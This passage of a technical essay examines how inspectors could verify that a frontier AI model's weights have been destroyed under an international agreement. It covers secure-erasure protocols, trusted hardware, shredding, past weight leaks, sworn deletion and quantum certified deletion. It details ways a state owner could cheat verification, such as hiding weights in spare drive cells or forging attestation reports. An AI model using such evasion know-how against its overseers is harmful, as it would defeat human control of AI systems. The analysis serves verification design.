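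Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a simple version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood to stand in for a warhead, and tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones. They could identify arrangements that differed significantly from the reference without learning how the cubes in a matching one were arranged. This was a proof of principle with seven detectors and one viewing angle, and the cubes were much simpler than a real warhead.

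Philippe and colleagues also worked out the owner's best chance of cheating. Suppose there are $n$ objects, one of them the reference, and the other $n-1$ are identical fakes. The owner prepares $n-1$ detector sets to suit the fakes and one to suit the reference. The fakes all pass if the inspector happens to pair the right set with the reference, which has a probability of $1/n$. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test misses with a probability of at most $\beta$. The owner's chance of escaping is therefore at most

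$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With ten objects and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.19, and repeating the test reduces it further.

### Where the reference comes from

*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, explains that repeating the protocol can't prove the objects are real, because it shows only that they are alike. If the reference isn't real, every object could be an identical empty container. Inspectors have to authenticate the reference by some other means and then guard it between inspections.

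The usual proposal is for the inspector to choose a missile on active duty and take the reference warhead from it. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) relies on the same reasoning, that a randomly chosen weapon is probably real because of where the inspectors found it. A state that relies on its missiles to deter attack has little reason to put fakes on them.

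Unlike a reference warhead, saved outputs don't have to be guarded as a single object, because many people outside the owner's control can hold dated copies. Repeating the test also takes almost no time, whereas Marleau and colleagues expected each neutron measurement to take between tens of minutes and hours. But deployment is weaker evidence for a model than for a warhead, because a company often has ordinary commercial reasons, such as running costs, to sell something other than its best model.

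In the protocol, the inspector chooses only after the owner has prepared everything, and Marleau and colleagues counted this among the protocol's more important parts. An AI inspection can copy it directly by having the owner commit first and the inspectors choose the saved answers afterwards.

### Can both sides trust the sealed machine?

The AI version still depends on electronics, which Glaser and colleagues tried to remove. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says that simple versions of these secure evaluations will probably be available soon, but that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The 2024 report adds that Nvidia did not design its protected mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips had not had enough real-world testing to justify confidence.

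Later tests support that caution. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed in 2025, that let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from its protected memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the trusted hardware in AMD's server processors, says the design isn't meant to stop such attacks, because it assumes the machine's host won't tamper with the silicon. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about large models on Intel and Nvidia hardware, also leaves physical attacks out of scope.

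That assumption may be reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but in a dismantlement inspection the host is the party suspected of cheating. Physical access isn't always necessary either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reported using software alone to extract the root secret behind the signed reports of one generation of AMD server processors. An owner with that secret could probably forge a report that a machine had loaded the flagship when it had loaded something else.

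Current trusted hardware in the owner's own building is therefore not good enough to settle a dispute between great powers. The hardware looks more trustworthy if neither side is ever alone with it. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded places resist physical attacks better, and here the guards would have to come from both sides. In Philippe and colleagues' protocol, the inspector picks some of the owner's detectors at random for the test and takes others home to check. The parties could do the same with a batch of identical servers, then destroy the one they used so that the weights couldn't leave with it. Even then, neither side would be certain that the chips had no hidden flaw.

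Mathematical proof could eventually replace the sealed machine. With *NanoZK* or *FlashProve-Next*, the owner would run the model on its own computers and prove that the committed weights gave the stated result. *FlashProve-Next* aims for proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary processor without learning even how many layers the model has. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* puts the computation needed for cryptographic proofs at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of running the model, which is far too much for a company serving millions of customers.

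An inspection needs only a few thousand tokens, generated once. A model with a trillion weights needs about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations per token, so 10,000 tokens take $2 \times 10^{16}$. A proof requiring ten thousand times as much computation would take $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which sixteen H100s could do in a few hours if they handled proofs as efficiently as ordinary AI work. They would probably be less efficient, but even at a hundredth of that efficiency the proof would take about two weeks. Confidence in the proof system is the harder problem, since *FlashProve-Next* dates only from November 2026 and outside cryptographers have had little time to look for mistakes.

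## Proving that a machine's memory has been wiped

Once the inspectors accept that a file is the real flagship model, the owner's technicians delete it. Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. An inspector at the screen sees an empty folder whether or not the data have been overwritten. She also can't rely on the machine's report that the disk is blank, because the owner controls the software that produces the report.

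She can, however, make the owner fill all of the machine's storage with data of her choosing, which leaves no room for the flagship. Cryptographers call a protocol that does this a proof of secure erasure. "Memory" in this literature means anything that stores data, including disks.

### Perito and Tsudik's protocol

Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), designed the first protocol for proving that a device's memory has been erased. It was meant for cheap wireless sensors that might carry malware. In its simplest form, the verifier sends the device $n$ random bits, where $n$ is the size of the device's memory in bits. The device stores them all and then sends them back.

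Suppose the device secretly keeps $b$ bits of its old data. That leaves $n-b$ bits to record the random string, and $n-b$ bits can tell apart at most $2^{n-b}$ of the $2^n$ equally likely strings. The chance of sending back the right one is therefore at most

$$\frac{2^{n-b}}{2^n} = 2^{-b}.$$

A device that kept just 100 bits of its old data, about a dozen letters of text, would have less than a one in $10^{30}$ chance of passing the erasure test, however fast it could compute.

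Sending everything back doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik looked for a shorter reply. An ordinary hash of the data won't do, because the device could update the hash as the bits arrived and throw each piece away afterwards. Instead they used a message authentication code (MAC), a hash that also needs a secret key. The key is the last $k$ bits of the random data:

$$K = R_{n-k+1} \ldots R_n, \qquad \text{reply} = \mathrm{MAC}_K(R_1 \ldots R_{n-k}).$$

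The device can't start computing the reply until it has the key, which arrives after all the other bits, so it must have stored them. To keep old data it would have to compute part of the MAC without the key or compress random bits, and it can do neither. Unlike the simple version, this one assumes that the MAC is strong, with a key of at least 128 bits.

Sending the random data to a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory took about 59 seconds, and computing the MAC took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the hash function.

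Perito and Tsudik also offered a shortcut for the second step, in which the device computes the MAC over only $t$ randomly chosen blocks. If a fraction $f$ of the blocks is missing, the probability of catching it is

$$1 - (1-f)^t.$$

With 1% of the blocks missing and 512 checked, this is 99.4%. (They print 99.94%, which seems to be a slip.)

### What the argument assumes

Random data can't be compressed, so the verifier can rule out compression by using a good source of randomness. She also has to know how much memory the device has and be sure that no other machine is helping it answer.

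Perito and Tsudik assumed that the adversary was a program running on someone else's hardware and couldn't alter the device. They remarked that if it could, one could easily prove such software checks impossible. In a dismantlement, the adversary owns the server and could be a state with its own chip engineers.

Even an unaltered solid-state drive has more storage than it reports, because it keeps spare cells to replace worn ones. If a server's drives report 60 terabytes and the spare cells add 5%, the random data written to wipe them never reach three terabytes of flash. The two-terabyte flagship model would fit there. To use that space, the owner would need to rewrite the drives' internal software, a modest job for an intelligence service. Inspectors would have to open a random sample of drives and count the memory chips.

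*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025), a study of small devices, notes that these protocols don't aim to defeat advanced forensics. They were meant to remove malware, which does no harm if it survives only as a faint physical trace. But a good laboratory might recover a model's weights from such a trace.

### Why a short seed fails

Sending 60 terabytes to every server is slow, but the verifier can't prove a wipe by sending a short seed, perhaps 256 random bits, for the server to expand with a standard generator until its disks are full. The expanded data looks random, but the server can regenerate it from the seed and return the correct MAC without overwriting its disks.

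But the server never has to store the data. It can keep the 32-byte seed, generate the data a piece at a time, feed each piece into the MAC and discard it, while the flagship stays on the disk. Sixty terabytes generated from that seed contain only 32 bytes of information, so the owner can compress them after all and the counting argument no longer applies. Perito and Tsudik pointed out this weakness in an earlier scheme for sensor networks, where a dishonest device could use computation in place of memory.

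The scheme fails because the owner knows the seed. Inspectors could instead keep the seed secret, expand it in a box they bring to the site, and stream the output to the servers. The owner could then neither predict nor regenerate the stream. This avoids the need for a long-distance link, but every byte still has to travel from the box to a disk, and the owner has to let a foreign machine into the data centre.

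Another solution is to hand over the seed but make the expansion very laborious to repeat. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs proposed a protocol of this kind in 2011, as Gil-Pons and colleagues recount. The device computes a long list of values, called labels, arranged in a graph. Each label is a hash of the labels before it:

$$L(v) = H\big(v \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \ldots \,\|\, L(p_j)\big),$$

where $p_1, \ldots, p_j$ are the nodes with arrows into $v$, and $\|$ means writing one string after another. The verifier then asks for some of the labels at short notice. A device that threw a label away has to recompute it, which may mean recomputing many of the labels it depends on.

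Proofs for such protocols use a pebble game played on a graph. A pebble on a node stands for a label in memory, and the player may put a pebble on a node only when all the nodes leading into it have pebbles. The number of moves needed with few pebbles indicates how long a device with too little free memory would take to answer.

The 2011 protocol can erase a device's whole memory with almost no traffic, but its running time grows with the square of the memory size. It is fast enough for a sensor, and Gil-Pons and colleagues timed it at 1.9 seconds for 8 kilobytes on the fastest of their three small devices. A 60-terabyte server holds about $2 \times 10^{12}$ labels of 32 bytes each, so erasing it would take on the order of $10^{24}$ hashes, or roughly a hundred million years at a billion hashes a second.

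Karvelas and Kiayias found a much faster construction in 2014, whose running time grows only slightly more than proportionally to the memory size. However, it provably erases only 1/32 of the memory. On the 60-terabyte server, that is less than two terabytes, and the rest could still hold 29 copies of the flagship.

### Timing the replies

All these protocols work only if the device can't reach another machine. If it can, the other machine can store the random data and supply the answers. For a wireless sensor, the verifier would have to jam the radio or put the sensor in a metal cage.

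*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) uses a time limit instead of isolating the device from outside help. Its protocols first fill the device's memory, either with random data or with labels computed from a seed by hashing along a graph. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, one per round, and rejects any answer that is wrong or late. A distant helper can't answer in time because the signal's round trip takes too long. The device can't recompute a missing label in time either, because the graph's structure requires too many hashes. Bursuc and colleagues proved bounds on a cheating device's chance of passing, and they say no earlier software-only protocol had a security proof that didn't assume isolation.

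The number of rounds determines how much of the memory the proof covers. Gil-Pons and colleagues report that 71 rounds are enough to show, with an error probability of one in a thousand, that the device has erased 90% of its memory. Covering 99% takes hundreds of rounds. On the 60-terabyte server, a 90% guarantee would leave six terabytes unaccounted for.

Timing the answers works less well in a data centre than with a sensor. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond limit lets a server get help from a machine up to 100 kilometres away. Solid-state drives need roughly a tenth of a millisecond to fetch a block, so the limit for disks can't be much shorter than that, and a helper 10 kilometres away could still answer in time. A hidden rack in the next room would add only microseconds. Inspectors in the building would do better to unplug every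 cable that leaves it, and to use the time limit mainly to stop the servers from recomputing labels.

### Tests on AI servers

The best evidence on AI hardware comes from *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey from the engineering firm Amodo Design. The team implemented the seed-and-graph method of Bursuc and colleagues, first on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and then on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. On the Raspberry Pi, the method wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of main memory, plus an attached drive.

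Many labels in the graph are easy to recompute, so a cheater could discard them, and the protocol can therefore store only the hard ones. For 130 gibibytes of memory, the server would have had to compute about 2,000 labels for each one it kept, which would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into pieces, each with its own smaller graph, greatly reduced the computation.

A smaller graph is also quicker to recompute, so the pieces can't be too small. The test machine's processor could compute about 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond limit, so the team chose a graph in which recomputing a label takes at least 65,536 hashes. That is a small margin if the owner is a state, because an owner whose processor was secretly twice as fast as the inspectors believed could discard labels and still answer in time. Inspectors could choose a larger graph, but the wipe would take longer.

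From these tests, the team estimated that a compute tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes to wipe, not counting disks. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after the first 12 gibibytes and averaged only 160 mebibytes a second over the full terabyte. At that rate, wiping the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system one drive at a time would take more than a day.

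For dismantlement, the disks matter more than the chips' memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Inspectors could erase the chips' memory by cutting the building's power for an hour. They need the 43-minute wipe if the machines have to keep running, or if the owner could store the flagship model in main memory while the disks are being filled.

A different test checks whether data have stayed in an AI chip's own memory. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, fill part of that memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, ask for a hash that requires reading them. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room, they have to come back over the slower link to the rest of the server. That adds a delay of about

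$$\Delta T \approx \frac{S}{B},$$

where $S$ is the amount of data and $B$ the speed of the link. For the 80 gigabytes in an H100 and a link of 64 gigabytes a second, the delay is over a second, while the chip could read its own memory in a few hundredths of a second.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators rather than proofs. They also use tiny rounding differences to identify which model of chip computed an answer, but these differences can't distinguish two chips of the same model, and the design accepts help from an identical chip. That is reasonable for checking how a customer uses its hardware, but in a dismantlement the identical chip could be one that the owner never declared. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for monitoring data centres, makes memory checks an optional addition to its main method, tapping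 the network cables.

### Ten thousand servers

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers, each with 60 terabytes of storage that it can write at 10 gigabytes a second. Filling one server takes

$$\frac{60 \times 10^{12}}{10 \times 10^{9}} = 6{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or 100 minutes. The speed is optimistic, but not absurdly so. It is roughly what sixty drives as slow as the one in the Amodo Design test would manage together if the server wrote to all of them at once. One drive after another, they would take about four days.

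Every server needs different random data. If they all received the same 60 terabytes, one server could keep them and answer for the others. The inspectors therefore have to send

$$10{,}000 \times 60\ \text{TB} = 600\ \text{PB}.$$

Over a link of 1 terabit a second, this takes $4.8 \times 10^6$ seconds, or about 56 days. A link would have to carry 800 terabits a second to keep all the servers busy for the full 100 minutes.

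Inspectors also can't wipe the servers one at a time and clear each one as it passes, since the owner could move the flagship from an unwiped server to a cleared one. Each server has to hold its random data until the last one is full, and then the inspectors have to test all of them together. For 56 days, a growing part of the data centre would be used only to store this random data.

Filling the memory would take less time if boxes on site expanded a secret seed into random data. A 400-gigabit link, which samdorey treats as the normal speed, carries 50 gigabytes a second, enough to feed five servers. About 2,000 boxes could fill the whole data centre's memory in 100 minutes. If the servers computed a graph themselves, no boxes would be needed, but the inspectors would have to know how fast the owner's processors are.

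Checking the servers is easy by comparison. The flagship takes up 1/30 of one server, so if inspectors request 204 randomly chosen blocks from each server, one that holds the whole flagship has about a one in a thousand chance of passing. Splitting the flagship among all 10,000 servers doesn't help the owner. Each server then has only a tiny share to hide, but the inspectors request about two million blocks in total, and the chance that none of them is missing is still about one in a thousand.

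A better place for the owner to hide data is the memory that the protocol can't fill because the machine needs it to run the wiping program. The Amodo Design team aims to get this below one gibibyte per system. Even at one gibibyte each, 10,000 servers would have more than ten terabytes of it, enough to hold five copies of the flagship in small pieces. Perito and Tsudik had the same problem with their sensors and proposed including the working memory in the MAC. The verifier can work out what that memory should contain from what she has sent. On a server, the inspectors would have to know the exact state of the operating system and drivers at the moment of the test, which is one more reason to use a very small operating system.

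### Overwriting, destroying keys and shredding

Organisations dispose of sensitive drives every day without this mathematics. The usual reference is the media-sanitisation guideline of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current version dates from September 2025 and distinguishes three levels. Clearing a drive, typically by overwriting it through its ordinary interface, protects against simple recovery attempts. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory. Destroying does the same and also leaves the drive unusable.

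NIST's "Guidelines for Media Sanitization" is written for an owner who wants the data gone and worries about who gets the drive next. In a dismantlement, the owner may want the data to survive, so a method that meets the guidelines may give an inspector no evidence that the data is gone.

If an owner overwrites its drives with zeros, the inspector has only the owner's word that the command reached every cell. Some hardware also checks that the commands to clear memory are authentic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's secure mode, describes how the driver clears memory that a program has finished with. It sends cryptographically signed commands to a security processor on the chip, which checks each signature and then writes zeros. This stops a dishonest cloud operator from forging the commands, but a foreign inspector would have to trust both the driver and the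 chip. A proof of secure erasure also overwrites memory, but with data that the owner couldn't have known in advance.

Destroying the encryption key is much faster. If a drive encrypts everything it stores, erasing the key makes its contents unreadable. NIST accepts this as a way to purge a drive if, among other conditions, the data were encrypted from the start and every copy of the key is gone. An inspector can't check that every copy is gone. The flagship takes up two terabytes, but its key may be only 32 bytes long, and an engineer could write it on a slip of paper. Destroying the key therefore works well for an honest owner who wants to get rid of a model, but does very little to convince a rival. Destroying the key also doesn't affect weights that are in use. *CloakLM*, a 2026 paper on protecting weights from theft, notes that Nvidia's secure mode controls who may read the chip's main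 memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, since decrypting them at every step would be too slow.

Shredding needs the least trust in the owner. Both sides can watch each drive go into the shredder, which also destroys the spare cells, the drive's internal software and the faint traces of old data. Flash chips are so dense that a large fragment can still hold readable data, so the pieces have to be very small. If each server's 60 terabytes sat on four drives, the data centre would have 40,000 drives. Shredding one every ten seconds would take under five days, compared with 56 days for sending random data over the terabit link.

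Shredding looks like the better choice for storage in a dismantlement, because drives are cheap next to AI chips and the parties can buy new ones for whatever the data centre does afterwards. Proofs of secure erasure are more useful for equipment that the parties want to keep, or equipment with memory that is hard to remove, such as network switches. They would also let inspectors repeat the check every few months without replacing the hardware.

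### One machine, at one moment

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines a device as securely erased if, at some point in the protocol, its entire writable memory equals the data that the verifier chose. The owner could still copy the flagship model back from a drive an hour later, so inspectors would have to seal the servers or stay with them.

The protocol also cannot account for a drive that the owner plugs in. The counting argument depends on the inspected machine having a fixed amount of memory, but a state can add more by buying another drive for a few hundred dollars. Certified deletion, a quantum method, tries to remove this dependence on a known memory size, but it works only for data that were encrypted in a special way beforehand.

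*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking what declared hardware does and ruling out hidden data centres as separate goals. Wiping serves only the first, so it can help show that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete.

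## Copies made earlier, and the limits of certified deletion

Wiping or shredding every declared drive does nothing about copies that somebody made before the inspectors arrived, and a model is quick to copy. At one byte per weight, a model with 1.05 trillion weights takes up 1.05 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Sending it over a link of 10 gigabits a second takes

$$\frac{1.05 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10 \times 10^{9}} = 840\ \text{seconds},$$

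or 14 minutes.

If a model has existed for nine months, its owner could have copied all of it out of the building by sending data steadily at 0.36 megabits a second, which is less than a video call uses. To rule this out afterwards, inspectors would need records of everything that left the building during those nine months, and they would have to trust whoever kept the records.

People forget backups and transfers, and engineers leave weights on test machines. Cloud providers also keep replicas of a customer's files on several drives, often in more than one building, and the customer may not know which ones. A government that promises in the ninth month to delete every copy could break that promise by accident, because nobody recorded the earlier copying with such a promise in mind.

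### Leaks and thefts of weights

The newest known case, from October 2026, involves Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and rented some of its development machines from a cloud provider. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, criminals attacked the provider on 23 October, used it to reach Fireworks' machines the next day, and got datasets and other AI-related data. Inc. Russia and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, both list model weights among the items that Fireworks says were compromised. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, adds that hackers had reached partly built models in a separate break-in earlier that month.

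None of these reports identifies the models. Fireworks mostly serves open models, so the weights were probably customers' fine-tuned versions rather than a laboratory's flagship. How the thieves got in matters more for dismantlement than which models they took. Customers had entrusted their data to Fireworks, which had put machines with another company, and the thieves came in through that company. A government could list its own copies accurately and still miss one held by a subcontractor.

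In January 2024 an unreleased model from the French company Mistral appeared online. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version. The best-known leak came in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced its LLaMA models. Meta had offered the weights only to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (Tech Newsday, 2023) reports that a user of the message board 4chan posted a file-sharing link that let anyone download two of the models.

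These cases became public mostly because the leaker published the weights or the victim had to notify customers. An intelligence service that stole a rival's flagship model would not publish the weights or notify anyone, so we can infer little from the public cases about how often states have succeeded.

Staff can also copy files for a long time before anyone stops them. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer that December, shortly before he left. The files described chips and training software rather than model weights, but someone with the right access could have copied weights the same way.

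A rival may not need a model's weights to copy its capabilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six companies based in China of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If the agencies are right, Chinese models already have some of the capabilities of the American flagship models, and would keep them after the flagships were deleted.

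### Sworn deletion

Courts and regulators often have to settle for a signed statement that the data is gone. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC said that Everalbum had kept photos from closed accounts and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Its order required the company to delete those photos and any face recognition models built from customers' photos, and to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. In 2022 the FTC ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms in a case over a children's diet app. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to do the same and to tell third parties to delete their copies.

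These orders are a useful precedent for defining covered systems, because they include models derived from the forbidden data, but they are a weaker precedent for verification. The FTC relied on the threat of prison for executives who lied and on its own power to investigate and sue, rather than searching every server that might have held a copy. Neither safeguard carries over to rival powers, where a government is more likely to reward than prosecute an official who lies to foreign inspectors on its orders.

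Even when no rival powers are involved, a signed assurance that data has been deleted can be false for years before anyone notices. Facebook learned in December 2015 that Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher whose quiz app had collected data on millions of its users, had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete it, and Kogan, the consultancy and a former employee, Christopher Wylie, all certified that they had. Wylie later told the Observer that Facebook had only asked him to tick a box on a form and post it back. In March 2018 Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed, and the New York Times reported that it had seen some of it. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted the data. In December 2019, more than a year after the consultancy became insolvent, the FTC ordered it to delete the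 data and any algorithms derived from it.

Facebook had the deletion certificates on file the whole time. Doubts about the deletion took more than two years to emerge, and they came out because an insider talked to journalists.

Recent promises about AI data have been no more reliable. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Dragos, a security company, sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique web address and decoy login details. Strangers later opened the addresses and used the logins. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI marketplace OpenRouter dropped three hosting companies from which attackers had stolen prompts. It also stopped listing 125 services as keeping no customer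 data.

Decoys like these expose a broken promise only when someone uses a copy that should have been deleted. A state that put a model on a drive and locked it in a safe would never trigger one.

### Certified deletion

Cryptographers have looked for stronger evidence of deletion than a signature. Certified deletion, unlike a proof of secure erasure, doesn't require the verifier to know how much memory the other side has.

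*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) explains its aim with a locked safe. Alice gives Bob a safe with a document inside and keeps the key. If Bob returns the safe, Alice knows that he can never read the document, even if he gets the key later. An encrypted file gives her no such assurance, because Bob can return the file and keep a copy. Broadbent and Islam used quantum states to build an equivalent of the safe.

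The scheme uses qubits, such as single photons, each carrying one bit. Alice can write the bit in either of two ways, called the computational and Hadamard bases. If Bob measures the photon in the basis that Alice used, he gets her bit. If he measures it in the other basis, he gets a random result and her bit is lost.

The idea is easiest to follow for a one-bit message $m$, in a version by Bartusek and Khurana that Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, set out. Alice sends $n$ qubits carrying random bits $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, each in a randomly chosen basis. She writes $\theta_i = 0$ if qubit $i$ is in the computational basis and $\theta_i = 1$ if it is in the Hadamard basis. She also sends an encrypted list of the bases and the bit

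$$c = m \oplus \bigoplus_{i:\,\theta_i = 0} x_i,$$

where $\oplus$ means adding bits and keeping only whether the total is odd or even. To read the message, Bob needs the key to the list. He then measures the computational qubits in their own basis and adds the results to $c$.

To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis and sends Alice the results. For the qubits she wrote in that basis, his results should match her bits, and this match is the certificate. For the others, his results are random, and measuring them has destroyed the bits he needed to recover $m$.

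Suppose Bob tries to keep the message by measuring everything in the computational basis. About half the qubits are in the Hadamard basis, and on each of those his result agrees with Alice's bit only half the time. His chance of producing a valid certificate is about

$$2^{-n/2},$$

which for 256 qubits is $2^{-128}$, or roughly one in $10^{38}$. Cheating on a few qubits is safer but pointless, because a single missing bit leaves the sum undetermined.

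Once Alice has accepted the certificate, Bob can't recover the message even with the key and unlimited computing power. But Broadbent and Islam point out that if Bob has the key before he deletes, he can extract the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a perfect certificate. The method therefore works only against someone who has never been able to read the data, whereas the owner of an AI model reads its weights every time the model runs.

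### From one bit to a terabyte

Later work has made the scheme more practical. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) notes that Broadbent and Islam's version needs a fresh key at least as long as the message. A 1.05-terabyte model would therefore need a key of at least that size. Bartusek and Khurana's *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) gave a general way to add certified deletion to many existing kinds of encryption, including public-key encryption, where the same short key can be reused. Kalai and Raizes's *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) removed the need for the sender to have quantum equipment, though the server that holds the data still needs it.

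The number of qubits required has been another obstacle. Chung and colleagues report that earlier schemes meeting the standard definition without idealised assumptions needed a number of qubits per bit proportional to the security level. At a typical level of 128, the model's 8.4 trillion bits would take on the order of $10^{15}$ qubits. Chung and colleagues' construction needs only slightly more than one qubit per bit for long messages.

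Laboratories are nowhere near either figure. Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023), in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*, demonstrated the protocol for the first time, at the University of Ottawa. They used the twist of a photon's wavefront to carry the data, which allows more than two states per photon. The error rate in the simplest version was 0.96%, well below the 11% at which the security argument fails. About 1,000 photons a second survived the trip through the equipment, and the best encoding carried 1.85 bits per message photon. Even if every photon had carried part of the message, sending the model would have taken

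$$\frac{8.4 \times 10^{12}}{1{,}000 \times 1.85} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 140 years.

The Ottawa experiment also had no quantum memory, so Bob had to choose between reading and deleting as each photon arrived. In *Device-independent quantum memory certification in two-point measurement experiments*, Santos, Tirler and colleagues (2026) certified that a single trapped ion had stored a qubit for 35 milliseconds. Other experiments have kept qubits for much longer, but a custodian of the model would need to keep trillions of them for months.

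### Why existing weights are out of reach

Better equipment would not help with models that already exist. Certified deletion rests on the no-cloning theorem, which has a short proof. Suppose a machine could copy two different quantum states whose overlap, a measure of how alike they are, is $s$. Quantum operations preserve overlap. Before copying it is $s$, and afterwards, with two copies of each state, it is $s \times s$. So

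$$s = s^2,$$

which is true only if $s$ is 0 or 1. No machine can copy states that partly overlap, and a photon written in one basis partly overlaps with a photon written in the other. An ordinary 0 and an ordinary 1 have an overlap of zero, so the theorem allows copying them, and computers do it constantly.

Ordinary training produces weights as classical bits. Their owner could encode them in qubits, delete the qubits and give a rival a valid certificate while keeping the original file on a drive. The protocol also lets Alice check that Bob has no copy of something she wrote, but it does not remove her own copy. In a dismantlement, the party under suspicion made the weights, so it is in Alice's position.

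A model that had only ever existed in quantum form could escape this problem. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes encryption that lets a quantum server compute on data it can't read and later prove that it has deleted the data. In principle, a company could run a model this way without ever holding it unencrypted. But nobody has a quantum computer remotely large enough to run an advanced AI model, let alone train one.

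Dismantlement requires the owner to lose the use of the model, and deleting the file is only a means to that. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) distinguishes revoking access to data from revoking the ability to compute a function. In secure software leasing, which *Publicly-Verifiable Deletion via Target-Collapsing Functions* (2023) explains, the user returns a quantum-encoded program and the lender checks the return. Even if an AI model were leased this way, a user who had run it for a year could have saved its answers and distilled a copy from them.

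### Split keys for future models

For models that nobody has trained yet, ordinary cryptography offers more. Before training starts, two rivals could agree that the weights will leave the chips only in encrypted form, under a key that neither has in full. Each picks a random share, and the key is

$$K = K_A \oplus K_B.$$

A party that knows only $K_A$ knows nothing about $K$, since every possible key remains equally likely. Sealed hardware combines the shares to run the model. Backups, cloud replicas and stolen files all contain the encrypted version.

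To retire the model, either party destroys its own share. Every encrypted copy then becomes useless, including forgotten ones. This is more convincing than destroying a drive's key, because the owner never had the whole key and the suspicious party can destroy a share itself. A hidden copy of $K_A$ is useless without $K_B$. Someone could still keep the encrypted file in case the encryption fails one day, a risk that Chung and colleagues raise about all encrypted data.

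The drawback of split keys is that each party can switch the model off from the first day. This might be attractive for a joint successor, although the parties would need rules for what happens if one of them withdraws its share in a crisis. They might also want a neutral custodian to hold spare shares in case of fire. But the systems to be dismantled are trained before there is any agreement, when a government is very unlikely to accept such a switch on its own national model. Split keys therefore look like a good way to make the joint successor retirable, but they do almost nothing to help retire the models it replaces.

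Certified deletion might have a small use here. A 256-bit share needs about 33,000 qubits at 128 per bit, which the Ottawa equipment could have sent in about half a minute. Once that many qubits can be stored reliably, a custodian could prove that they had deleted an unused spare share.

### Sealed chips and narrow cables

The chips still have to work on unencrypted weights, so the split key is only as secure as the hardware that combines the shares. An owner who reads the chips' memory once, in the first week of training, has a copy that later precautions can't affect, so the sealed hardware has to be ready before the first training step.

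Much of the technology needed for verification does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop openly vetted designs for the security features on chips, a way to check that a finished chip matches its design, and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. They add that countries may have to replace insecure chips. Harack and colleagues propose putting special verification hardware into data centres and building one data centre that both sides have checked, possibly on neutral ground. Training the joint successor there would be simpler than securing every data centre in two countries. MIRI likewise thinks that monitoring every copy of a deployed model may be feasible if the weights stay in a few data centres, safe from theft.

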